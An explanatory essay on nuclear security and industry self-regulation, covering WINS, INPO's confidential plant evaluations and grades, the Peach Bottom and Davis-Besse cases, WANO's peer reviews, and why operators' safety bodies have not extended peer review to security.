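# The World Institute for Nuclear Security and what industry bodies can do for security

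## What is nuclear security, and who is responsible for it?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate harm involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Governments write the rules, but a nuclear site's operator, the organisation licensed to run it, is responsible for most of its guards, fences, cameras and computer defences. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental membership body in Vienna, opened in 2008 so that people who do this work could learn from one another. Its founders' model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect and grade one another's plants.

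INPO's concern is nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. In the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, for example, a tsunami flooded the Japanese plant's backup generators, the cooling failed and three reactor cores melted. In 2014, by contrast, someone deliberately damaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. The sabotage shut the reactor down and did roughly €30 million of damage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit that led the founding of WINS and publishes an index of countries' nuclear security. Investigators spent seven years on the case and confirmed that an insider was responsible, but they never found enough evidence to charge anyone.

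An accident and an attack can have much the same consequences. Byttebier's *nuclear safety & nuclear security*, a set of slides from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the worldwide safety body that operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, says they differ in cause. Physics behaves predictably, so a plant can write detailed procedures in advance. People with bad intentions behave confusingly, so the guidance for dealing with them has to be more improvised. They can also use what they learn about a plant, as when a thief who has seen the guards' rota chooses the hour of a theft, while publishing an inspection schedule has no effect on how fast a pipe corrodes.

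### What needs protecting, and from whom

The worst materials to lose are highly enriched uranium and plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated from spent fuel, because someone could build a nuclear bomb from either. NTI (2023) counted 22 countries with a kilogram or more of these materials. NTI (2026) estimates that Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the world's stock.

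The main worry with reactors and other nuclear facilities is sabotage, which could release dangerous amounts of radiation (NTI, 2020). In the 2023 count, 46 countries and Taiwan had such facilities, many more than had bomb material. Radioactive sources are even more widespread because hospitals, factories and farms use them. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but an attacker could scatter their contents or expose people to them.

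The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, counted 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The total includes unauthorised disposal as well as theft and smuggling, and only 359 of the incidents had a likely link to trafficking or malicious use.

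The record of nuclear theft and sabotage points more towards insiders, meaning employees, contractors, guards or anyone else with authorised access, than towards the outside terrorists and other criminals most people picture. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), by staff at the non-profit NTI, states that insiders had a part in nearly every documented case whose details are known. Insiders are well placed to carry out such acts because they can already pass through several layers of protection, know where the weak points are, have their colleagues' trust and can spend months planning.

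The Doel inquiry also found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded by increasing surveillance and making wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present together. Elsewhere, basic measures are often missing. NTI found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff at nuclear facilities to report suspicious activity.

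Cyber attackers can be insiders or outsiders. The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, rates a cyberattack alone as very unlikely to get nuclear material out of a site. The greater danger is that it could help other attackers by disabling an alarm, corrupting the records of how much material a site holds, or supplying a forged electronic pass that lets armed intruders through a gate. An attack on a reactor's control systems could also help a saboteur directly.

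### Who does what

The main nuclear security treaty is the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. "Physical protection" is the older term for most of what people now call nuclear security. In 2005 the parties agreed an amendment that extended the treaty to nuclear facilities, though 47 countries had yet to ratify it when NTI published its 2026 index. The amended treaty contains twelve "fundamental principles", whose text appears in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009). Parties must apply these principles so far as is "reasonable and practicable", which gives them wide discretion.

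Under Principle A, the state is entirely responsible for having a protection regime. Under Principle E, the state should ensure that "the prime responsibility for the implementation of physical protection" rests with licence holders, such as operators and shippers. The two principles are compatible because the government has to ensure that protection exists and is good enough, while the licence holder has to provide it.

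Diplomats tend to emphasise the state's responsibility for nuclear security. Barrow (2023), in *Nuclear Security at the Multilateral and Industry Levels*, a paper for an NTI meeting, objected that the usual claim that states alone are responsible does not match practice, because operators and transporters do most of the work of designing, running and maintaining security measures. The operator also usually pays for them. An industry body could therefore matter in practice, because most of the people who work with the equipment are employed by its potential members.

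The regulator stands between the state and the operator. Principle C calls for a system of licensing and inspection with effective sanctions, and Principle D for a regulator independent of whoever promotes or uses nuclear energy. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian sites. In 2026 the United States had the largest fall in score of any country in the history of the NTI index, and the biggest reason was the erosion of the NRC's independence.

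Regulators work in two broad styles. Some prescribe the security measures that operators must install. Others, such as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, set an outcome and leave the operator to work out how to reach it. The second style gives operators more freedom but requires more competence, since they have to design a defence and show that it would work. Many countries could reasonably mix the two, prescribing measures for lower-risk material and setting outcomes for the sites where an attack would do most harm.

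### The design basis threat

The state tells operators what to defend against in a document called the design basis threat, which describes the number and capabilities of the attackers an operator must be able to defeat.

The IAEA recommends that states decide in stages which attackers nuclear sites must be protected against. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers in a national threat assessment. Officials then rule out those who lack the means to cause unacceptable harm and, more cautiously, those who seem to lack the motive. They must not rule anyone out because existing defences would stop them, since an operator might later remove those defences. They combine the remaining attackers into a few credible types, adjust these for policy, and tailor them to particular sites.

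The result can look like a filled-in form. In the IAEA's blank template, the state enters the number of attackers, whether they are armed, and what weapons and how much explosive they have. It also enters whether they are willing to kill or die, and whether an insider helps them, actively or passively.

Officials can adjust a design basis threat for policy reasons. They will assume stronger attackers if they want a margin for uncertainty, but may assume weaker ones after weighing the cost of protection against its benefit. Operators can give the regulator their own estimates of that cost. A design basis threat is therefore partly a forecast and partly a decision about how much protection the state will ask operators to pay for.

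It also sets the limit of the operator's main responsibility. Defeating attackers above a certain level of capability is primarily the state's job, though the operator may still have to help. On 17 May 2026 a drone carrying a large explosive charge damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed backup diesel generators, the agency's head told its board (IAEA, 2026). It is hard to imagine a utility running its own air defences against such attacks. Even in a smaller attack, the site's guards respond first and police or soldiers follow. Of the 50 countries and areas in the NTI count, 33 hold joint exercises between the two groups, 21 of them every year.

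Once the threat is defined, the regulator gives the definition to the affected operators. Each operator works out with the regulator how such attackers might attack its site, including which route they might take, how long each barrier would delay them, and how likely a sensor would be to detect them. The operator then designs its defences against those scenarios and writes a security plan, which the regulator evaluates. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat about every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something changes. This process happens largely out of public view because a design basis threat is sensitive information, and Principle L of the amended Convention calls on states to protect any information whose disclosure could compromise a site.

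### What the IAEA does, and for whom

The IAEA says that each state is responsible for nuclear security within its borders, and that its own role is to strengthen the international framework and coordinate cooperation. It does not police any of these arrangements. Since 2006 it has published the Nuclear Security Series, guides ranging from general objectives to technical detail. The central document on protecting nuclear material and facilities dates from 2011, and governments are now revising it. The agency also organises advisory missions in which experts from other countries review a state's arrangements. NTI counts more than 100 such missions since 1996.

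None of the guidance is binding. Its recommendations are for states, and each state decides which of them to turn into requirements. Operators read the guides, and the IAEA names them among the intended users of its guide to design basis threats, but operators have little part in writing the guidance. Barrow found that meetings of the committee that approves the series are mostly for regulators, with a few industry associations as observers, and a company usually gets a say only if its own government asks for one. A security manager who wants to know how a counterpart abroad solved the same problem needs another source.

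### Five things an industry body can do

An industry body can try to fill that gap in several ways, and they differ a good deal in strength. From weakest to strongest, it can:

1. Lobby. The body puts its members' case to governments and regulators. Companies did this at the Nuclear Industry Summits, which ran alongside the Nuclear Security Summits that world leaders held between 2010 and 2016.
2. Share information. Members tell one another what went wrong and what worked. WANO circulates reports on incidents at other plants, and WINS publishes guides to good practice.
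3. Certify people. The body trains and examines individuals and vouches for the ones who pass, as WINS does for people who manage security.
4. Inspect members. Experienced staff from other sites examine one site against agreed criteria, a practice known as peer review. INPO and WANO both do this for safety.
5. Punish members. A site that performs badly suffers for it, for instance through a fine, a poor grade that others act on, or expulsion.

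Strength here means how far the body can get a reluctant member to change. Lobbying doesn't require such a member to do anything, and a guide to good practice can go unread. A certificate is evidence of what a manager knows, which is of limited use if the manager has no budget for a new fence. Inspectors would at least find out about the fence, but they need access to arrangements that the law may require the site to keep secret, and the site can ignore a bad report if it has no consequences. A body need not adopt these measures in order of strength, so it can inspect plants without ever certifying people.

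Self-regulation usually means that an industry sets standards for its own members and checks that they meet them. Byttebier called WANO "a kind of self-regulator" that complements the official one. But WANO's membership is voluntary, although every nuclear power plant in the world belongs, and an industry body, unlike an official regulator, cannot withdraw an operating licence. Any power it has comes from its members' consent, or from outsiders such as insurers and regulators who take its judgements seriously.

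"Industry" is hard to define in this field. Barrow pointed out that in many countries, government organisations or state-owned enterprises design, build and run the nuclear sites, and some hold licences for military as well as civil material. Nuclear Transport Solutions, a British company that ships nuclear material, belongs to a public body but is funded by the revenue from its services. Where the government owns the operator and also employs the regulator, the independence set out in Principle D is harder to achieve, and an outside check by peers might be more useful. Such a check might also be harder to arrange, because a body that punished a state-owned member would in effect be punishing a government.

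## How does INPO get American operators to improve safety?

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The utilities set up INPO later that year because the accident had shown that the industry needed more competent people to run its plants, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). No federal agency had told them to. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident, gave INPO some early standing by naming it as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants independently.

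Ellis (2015), who once ran INPO, gave part of the credit in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* to W. S. Lee of the utility Duke Power, and part to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. The law has never required membership, but every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged from the start. INPO had 22 members at the beginning of 2025, according to the chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Their dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors they have, paid for most of its budget of about $110 million.

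### One evaluation, step by step

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation, which each site hosts about every two years. The fullest public description is in INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Analysts first review the plant's data, and then a team of 15 to 20 people visits. The team includes INPO staff, peers on loan for the visit (such as senior reactor operators from other utilities), someone from the host company, and an industry executive as an adviser. Utilities lent INPO more than 600 peers for short assignments in 2006, and INPO expected about 650 in 2025. The peers have current experience of the work they are judging, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

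The team measures the plant against INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which now cover 15 areas, from maintenance and radiation protection to leadership. Members help write the criteria and know them in advance, so Ellis called the evaluation an "open book quiz". The criteria go beyond what the law requires. An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with particular federal rules, while INPO's team looks for where the plant falls short of the industry's best practice.

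Team members watch people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They then write down the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement". For example, one objective in a 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, was that managers should monitor and assess what happens at the station. The evaluator found that managers and supervisors did not watch and coach their staff enough, and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance often. An executive at the utility that ran the plant later sent the field notes from this evaluation to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

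The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, where INPO also passes on impressions that it leaves out of the written report. After the previous evaluation of Peach Bottom, for example, it told the company that plant managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they expected someone higher up to overrule them.

The chief executive also learns the plant's grade. This practice began in 1983, when INPO prepared a set of indicators on each station for its annual meeting of chief executives. One indicator was a judgement of the station's overall performance, which INPO later turned into a number. There are five grades, from 1 for excellent to 5 for a plant whose safety margin is "substantially reduced". Some accounts mention four, perhaps because by 2007 INPO had not given a 5 for over a decade.

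The utility replies to each area for improvement with specific commitments, which go into the final report. The next team checks whether they worked, and a plant with a poor grade gets extra visits before then.

INPO has since made the process lighter for good performers. Since 2021 it has alternated between full peer reviews, which 18 to 25 people carry out under WANO's programme, and smaller visits with a core team of four. Between visits its staff follow each plant's data continuously, with one person responsible for about six stations, and plant managers get an updated assessment twice a quarter. Stations that do well get only routine attention. Just under 70 percent of stations were in that category at the start of 2026, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030.

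### Why a utility would listen

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so its influence has to come from elsewhere.

**Other chief executives.** INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member utilities, so the people who oversee INPO run the companies it grades. That could easily make it timid, but Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice-president for industry strategy, says in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026) that these chief executives expect it to be demanding. When a utility doesn't respond to INPO, INPO's head goes to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. Utilities have also had to appear before INPO's own board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend a utility's membership, though it had never done so by 2007.

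Chief executives also meet at INPO's annual conference. Accounts of INPO often describe a closed session there in which the executives see how one another's plants rank. But according to INPO's own 2007 account, the grade goes privately to the chief executive concerned, and members should not share the details of each plant's evaluation. Even so, a chief executive who sits on a board with rivals would presumably not want to have the worst plant in the country, and Ellis named both the conference and peer pressure among the reasons INPO works.

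Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own. They have told INPO to let the insurer see their evaluation reports. INPO states that the results affect what members pay but not by how much, so the size of this incentive is unclear. The threat of losing cover is probably stronger. INPO noted that a suspended member would find it harder to get insurance, and the NRC requires operators to insure their plants against damage. Although INPO membership is voluntary, suspension could therefore put a company's permission to operate at risk.

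**Accreditation of training.** Plants must have accredited training programmes for the people who operate, maintain and support them. INPO's staff evaluate the programmes, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The board sits in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities. A panel can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation, which comes up for renewal every six years. The NRC has had its own training rule since 1993 and accepts that meeting the board's standards satisfies it. Place called accreditation the only INPO activity tied directly to NRC regulation.

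The federal regulator, the NRC, can order a plant to shut down, so a utility that ignores INPO has to consider what the NRC might find later. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations on site. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it has to make sure the NRC finds out. The two bodies otherwise stay separate, partly because plant staff might say less to evaluators they took for government inspectors.

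**Confidentiality.** Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO argues that people speak frankly about problems only if they trust others to keep the information private and use it constructively. Confidentiality thus helps INPO find problems, but it also spares the utility public pressure to fix them.

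Information-sharing can be compulsory too. Plants report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, within six working days in urgent cases, and INPO tells the rest of the industry about the important ones. When a report includes recommendations, members must act on them, and evaluators check that they have.

### Peach Bottom

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s illustrates most of these pressures and shows how long a company can resist them. The main source is a January 1988 letter from Zack Pate, then INPO's president, to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The letter gives INPO's version of events, but when Austin forwarded it to the NRC, the company accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response.

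INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. Managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO followed it with a special letter. In April 1986 it sent a small team to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately after an error with the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

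Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers told managers what they had seen, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. Two decades later the plant was in the news again because guards had been sleeping.

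INPO now pressed harder. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. Another evaluation in September produced another 5. At the exit meeting in October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, but gave way after Pate insisted. The file was about seven inches of interview material with no written analysis. Witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

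Pate wrote to the board's committee a month later. He called the affair an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, blamed head office, and objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at corporate level. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials. By the end of January the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation and was looking for another to lead it.

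INPO had made a broadly correct diagnosis of the trouble more than two years before the shutdown. The company's leaders heard it in person several times but did too little until the regulator closed the plant. INPO's evaluators also failed to discover the sleeping, and Pate wrote that conditions had been worse than the company had led INPO to believe. People behave differently when a visiting team is watching, so an evaluation is a poor way to find out what happens on an ordinary night shift.

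### Hostages of each other

According to the best-known explanation, competing companies pay for INPO to criticise them because the public and politicians judge nuclear power as a whole. An accident at the worst-run plant would therefore hurt the owners of the best-run one, so every utility has a reason to care how the others operate and to accept scrutiny in return. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a mostly admiring history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this explanation, and INPO explains its members' support in the same way.

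The claim that accidents hurt everyone is well supported. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, although a Japanese company had run the plant that failed. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, adds that the accident halted an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States. Three Mile Island is weaker evidence. By Ellis's count, American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97 of them, but high costs and slower growth in demand had already led utilities to cancel projects before the accident.

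A shared risk may not be enough to make companies behave. Utilities depended on one another just as much in 1978, but they created INPO only after an accident. The hostage argument also explains good performers better than bad ones. A careless company saves money by cutting corners, while the rest of the industry suffers much of the damage if something goes wrong. Philadelphia Electric had as much to lose from a nuclear accident as anyone, yet it brushed INPO off for years. The argument explains why other utilities wanted Peach Bottom fixed, but they still needed a way to make Philadelphia Electric fix it.

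A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep bad news about any plant from the public, because one plant's troubles can damage the whole industry.

Ellis thought that American utilities had been unusually well placed to cooperate because they had been through the same crisis, mostly served separate regions, and used nearly identical technology with few secrets to protect. Some of them have since begun to compete with one another, but INPO reports that they still share information. This suggests that cooperation can survive some rivalry once it is established, though it may be harder to start among rivals.

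### Has INPO made plants safer?

American plants run much better than they did. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven. Ellis's slides give slightly different starting figures but show the same trend.

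It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare them with. The timing is inconclusive too. Output rose only from about 60 percent of the maximum in 1980 to 66 percent in 1990, so most of the gain came more than ten years after INPO's founding. INPO may have needed that long to develop its methods and change how people worked, but other things were changing too.

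The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island. Electricity markets were deregulated too, and from the late 1990s many plants sold their power at market prices, which gave their owners a stronger reason to keep them running. Mergers brought more plants under companies that specialised in running them, and INPO's membership shrank from 27 to 22 between 2007 and 2025. A company can also raise its output by refuelling faster, so higher output is weak evidence of better safety.

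Automatic shutdowns are a better measure of safety, because each one means that something has gone wrong and activated the plant's protective systems. But owners have their own reasons to prevent them. Place told Camacho that recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Khan (1998) tried to isolate INPO's effect with a computer simulation. Khan modelled how information flows through the industry through INPO, then connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. In the results, as Camacho summarises them, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This shows that shared lessons could plausibly produce the kind of improvement that occurred. We can't use the simulation to measure how much of the improvement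 they did produce, because its results depend on how strongly Khan assumed that utilities learn.

INPO's campaigns on single problems offer somewhat more direct evidence. Main generator failures that interrupted production doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to five across the industry. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004. Three years later it reported only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve, but performance later recovered enough for INPO to suspend the visits. It took up the problem again in 2016 when new faults appeared. It is hard to tell how much such campaigns help, because INPO starts them when a problem is unusually bad, and some of those problems would have eased anyway.

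Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at a March 2026 conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did, while the plant still met every federal requirement (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). This is some outside evidence that INPO's broader criteria are useful, though he didn't say how often it happened.

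Recent results are good but a little uneven. Automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030, its term for incidents that could be precursors to something worse. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were modest.

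### Davis-Besse and the secret grades

The most serious evidence against INPO comes from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water, had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while the plant's operator belonged to INPO, and NRC inspectors had missed it too.

INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that determine whether staff put safety first. It told every American plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own attitude to safety and find any abnormal readings that nobody could explain. Evaluators then checked that plants had done so. In 2003 INPO also began visits focused on leaks and corrosion of this kind.

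All of this came after the discovery. INPO's 2007 account of the case doesn't say what its evaluators had told Davis-Besse beforehand, and its evaluation reports are private. The evaluators may have missed the warning signs, or they may have raised them and been ignored by the company, as at Peach Bottom. The remedies would differ, because the first would be a failure of inspection and the second a failure to put enough pressure on the company.

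One objection to INPO's secret grades is that people who live near a plant can't find out whether the industry considers it excellent or barely acceptable. Nor can they judge whether INPO is good at its job. INPO replies that if outsiders misused its reports, members would be less willing to give it information, and INPO would find it harder to be candid about what needs fixing. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, so the public does have some information about plant safety.

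INPO's reply is convincing for interviews and detailed findings, but less so for the grade, since a single number wouldn't reveal who had said what. However, INPO might grade less honestly if it published the results. Utilities would have far more to lose from a 4 if investors and lawyers could see it, and the utilities' chief executives sit on INPO's board. The Peach Bottom correspondence offers a rare view of the system from inside, and the copy in the NRC's files carries the stamp of a Freedom of Information request.

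### INPO in 2026

INPO now has about 300 staff and some 60 people on loan from the industry. Its work matters more than it used to because the NRC is planning to do less. Camacho reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has justified a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh described INPO's scrutiny as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". At the March conference, he said the efforts of operators and INPO made him confident in the regulatory changes.

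Nieh was working at INPO, on loan from the utility Southern Nuclear, when President Trump nominated him to the NRC in 2025, according to Nuclear News. That gives him first-hand knowledge of what INPO's evaluators do, but it also means the NRC's chairman is vouching for a body he recently worked for.

Relying on INPO to replace inspections carries a risk. Some of INPO's influence comes from the NRC standing behind it, and at Peach Bottom it took an order from the NRC to force the company to change. If the NRC withdraws because the industry polices itself well, that self-policing may weaken. King answered that the NRC can adjust its oversight again if something unexpected happens.

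The other uncertainty is whether new companies will join. Dozens of firms want to build reactors, many of them start-ups with Silicon Valley backgrounds. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's supplier programme, which is a looser tie than full membership. Oklo hoped to join that programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy did not rule out joining.

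Their hesitation is understandable, because INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors and a small company may see them as more bureaucracy. Start-ups also have designs to protect, and INPO has been negotiating non-disclosure agreements so that the two sides can talk. The start-ups differ from the utilities of 1979 in nearly every respect that Ellis thought important: they compete directly, use different technologies, and haven't been through an accident together. Yet if the hostage argument is right, an accident at one of their reactors would hurt the established utilities too. Place made this point to Gallier, and INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need.

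By 4 July, four privately developed microreactors in the pilot programme had achieved a sustained chain reaction, and a fifth soon followed, according to TRTR (2026), the newsletter of an association for test and research reactors. Nuclear News' *Industry Update—July 2026* (2026) reported that Aalo's was the fourth. The Energy Department authorised the reactors, which avoided the NRC's usual multi-year review.

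On 21 July TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) called the membership a commitment to safety. The company may also have had a practical reason to join. It is going through the ordinary NRC licensing process, so it must meet the NRC's training rule, and INPO accreditation is the established way to do that. The pilot companies don't yet face that pressure, but they may once they want to sell electricity. They will then probably need an NRC licence and will certainly want insurance, and insurers use INPO's standards to help decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

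## Why do the operators' safety bodies leave security out?

INPO mainly serves American plants. WANO does similar work worldwide, and it too began with an accident. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine convinced operators that trouble at one plant affected all of them, and in 1989 they met in Moscow to sign a charter (WANO, 2019). WANO's members had 460 reactors in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. WANO has its headquarters in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and is setting up a fifth in Shanghai.

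WANO took its main tool, the peer review, from INPO. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how the reviews worked in their first decade or so. They started in 1991, and by early 2000 half the world's plants had hosted one. A plant has to ask for a review, and the visiting team treats the station manager as its customer. The reviewers note where the plant's practice departs from its own standards or the industry's, agree on which observations matter, and group those into findings and recommendations. Many people at the host plants saw the visit as just another burden.

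After Fukushima, WANO moved to reviewing plants every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also began to grade plants from 1 to 5, as INPO does, and to review companies' head offices. Because the IAEA publishes the reports of its own safety missions to plants, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish their results too, but decided against it. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, defended the decision in a 2017 interview with World Nuclear News, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He said WANO could be "far more aggressive and forthright" about a weak plant if its words stayed private. Wahlström and his co-authors had already observed that publication often made the IAEA's reports rather diplomatic.

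WANO has less hold over its members than INPO has, mainly because of what can happen after an inspection. The inspections themselves matter less, since an American plant's full INPO evaluation now also counts as its WANO review. A utility that ignores INPO has to think about a single regulator that can close its plant and a single mutual insurer that reads its evaluations. WANO's members answer to more than 30 governments, and outsiders who want to see a review must have a legitimate reason and sign a confidentiality agreement. Expulsion would be a poor threat, because the industry would then know less about the plant that worried it most. WANO does have peer pressure, because chief executives share performance results at a closed general meeting every two years, which Prozesky said helps push the weaker companies to improve.

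### Outside the mission

In 2012 WANO and WINS announced a joint working group on the interface between safety and security. Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman, said in the press release (WANO 2012) that the two were hard to fit together, partly because countries divide responsibilities differently between operators and governments. He presented the project as consistent with WANO's safety mission and did not propose adding security to that mission.

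Two years later Jo Byttebier, who directed WANO's programme for sharing operating experience, told an IAEA conference that WANO had no mission regarding nuclear security. He gave practical reasons. A plant handles a security problem in the same steps as a safety problem. It analyses the risk, finds the causes, decides on corrective actions and carries them out. But the corrective actions contain sensitive information, and national or regulatory restrictions limit what members can share. Byttebier regretted this. Speaking from his own experience and not for WANO, he said a method like WANO's would benefit security, and that operators would ultimately need peer evaluations of their security.

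WANO does not seem to have changed its position since. It still describes its reviews as covering nuclear safety and plant reliability (WANO). *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the themes of WANO's September 2026 general meeting in Tokyo were performance trends, artificial intelligence and new reactor types. When Place described INPO's mission to Gallier in January 2026, he likewise spoke of safety and reliability and did not mention security. None of these sources states a refusal to cover security, and a reviewer who noticed a security problem would presumably report it. Still, neither body publicly offers to review or grade a plant's security.

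### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

Byttebier stressed the obstacle of secrecy law, which clearly restricts what a plant can tell a foreigner but doesn't stop operators in one country from helping one another. British operators, their regulator and the energy ministry approved joint guidance on security culture in 2013, according to the Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Industry (civil) Security Sub Group*. In the United States, two member plants of the Utilities Service Alliance hosted the NRC's pilot cyber security inspections in 2017, and the alliance's cyber team used what it learned to prepare for the full inspections. Secrecy law therefore explains WANO's position better than INPO's, since INPO could presumably build a team of reviewers with American security clearances.

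WANO has a harder problem because it depends on sending people across borders, and few governments would want a reviewer from a rival power studying their guards. But governments do admit foreigners on other terms, such as the IAEA's advisory missions on security. In 2024 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had run Fukushima Daiichi, asked for one at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The team had five members, according to Nordot, a Japanese news service.

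After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, the power to audit every member state's aviation security. By 2019 ICAO had carried out over 430 audits in 180 states and regularly published the combined results, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Airports have secrets too, so secrecy alone can't explain why nuclear sites have no comparable system.

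The second obstacle is that attackers could use a shared report of a security failure. If a cooling pump fails, the operator can tell every plant in the world who made it, which part broke, how long it was out of service and how the staff repaired it. More detail makes the report more useful without making another pump more likely to fail. If an intruder alarm fails, the same details would help other plants just as much, but they would also help an intruder, especially at sites that have the same alarm and haven't yet fixed it. The operator therefore has to leave out the make, the place and the exact fault, which are what an engineer at another plant would most like to know.

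Reports of security failures can still be useful without the sensitive details. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, intruder detectors were defective in 15 places, and the regulator judged the backup measures insufficient in ten of them. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the plant had been vulnerable for about a year. These figures were published without showing where the detectors were. TEPCO also published a report on the root causes of these failures and of a separate case in which someone had misused an identity card, along with the company's culture and a plan for improvement. A security manager in another country could use this information to ask whether their own company had the same bad habits.

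Delaying the release of reports would also help, since a fault is less useful to an attacker once every plant has fixed it. Byttebier noted that removing identifying details from some safety reports had worked, and thought security was "in urgent need" of some such mechanism. The risk that an attacker will read the reports is therefore a good reason to edit them and restrict who gets them, but a weaker reason to share nothing.

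### Measuring against a secret threat

A peer reviewer also needs a standard to measure against. In safety this is fairly simple, because steel corrodes the same way in every country. The standard for a guard force depends on the design basis threat, which each state sets and keeps secret. A force that is ample in one country might be far too small in another, so a security score of "2" might not mean the same thing in France and Pakistan. A visiting team that didn't know the threat couldn't judge whether a site had enough guards.

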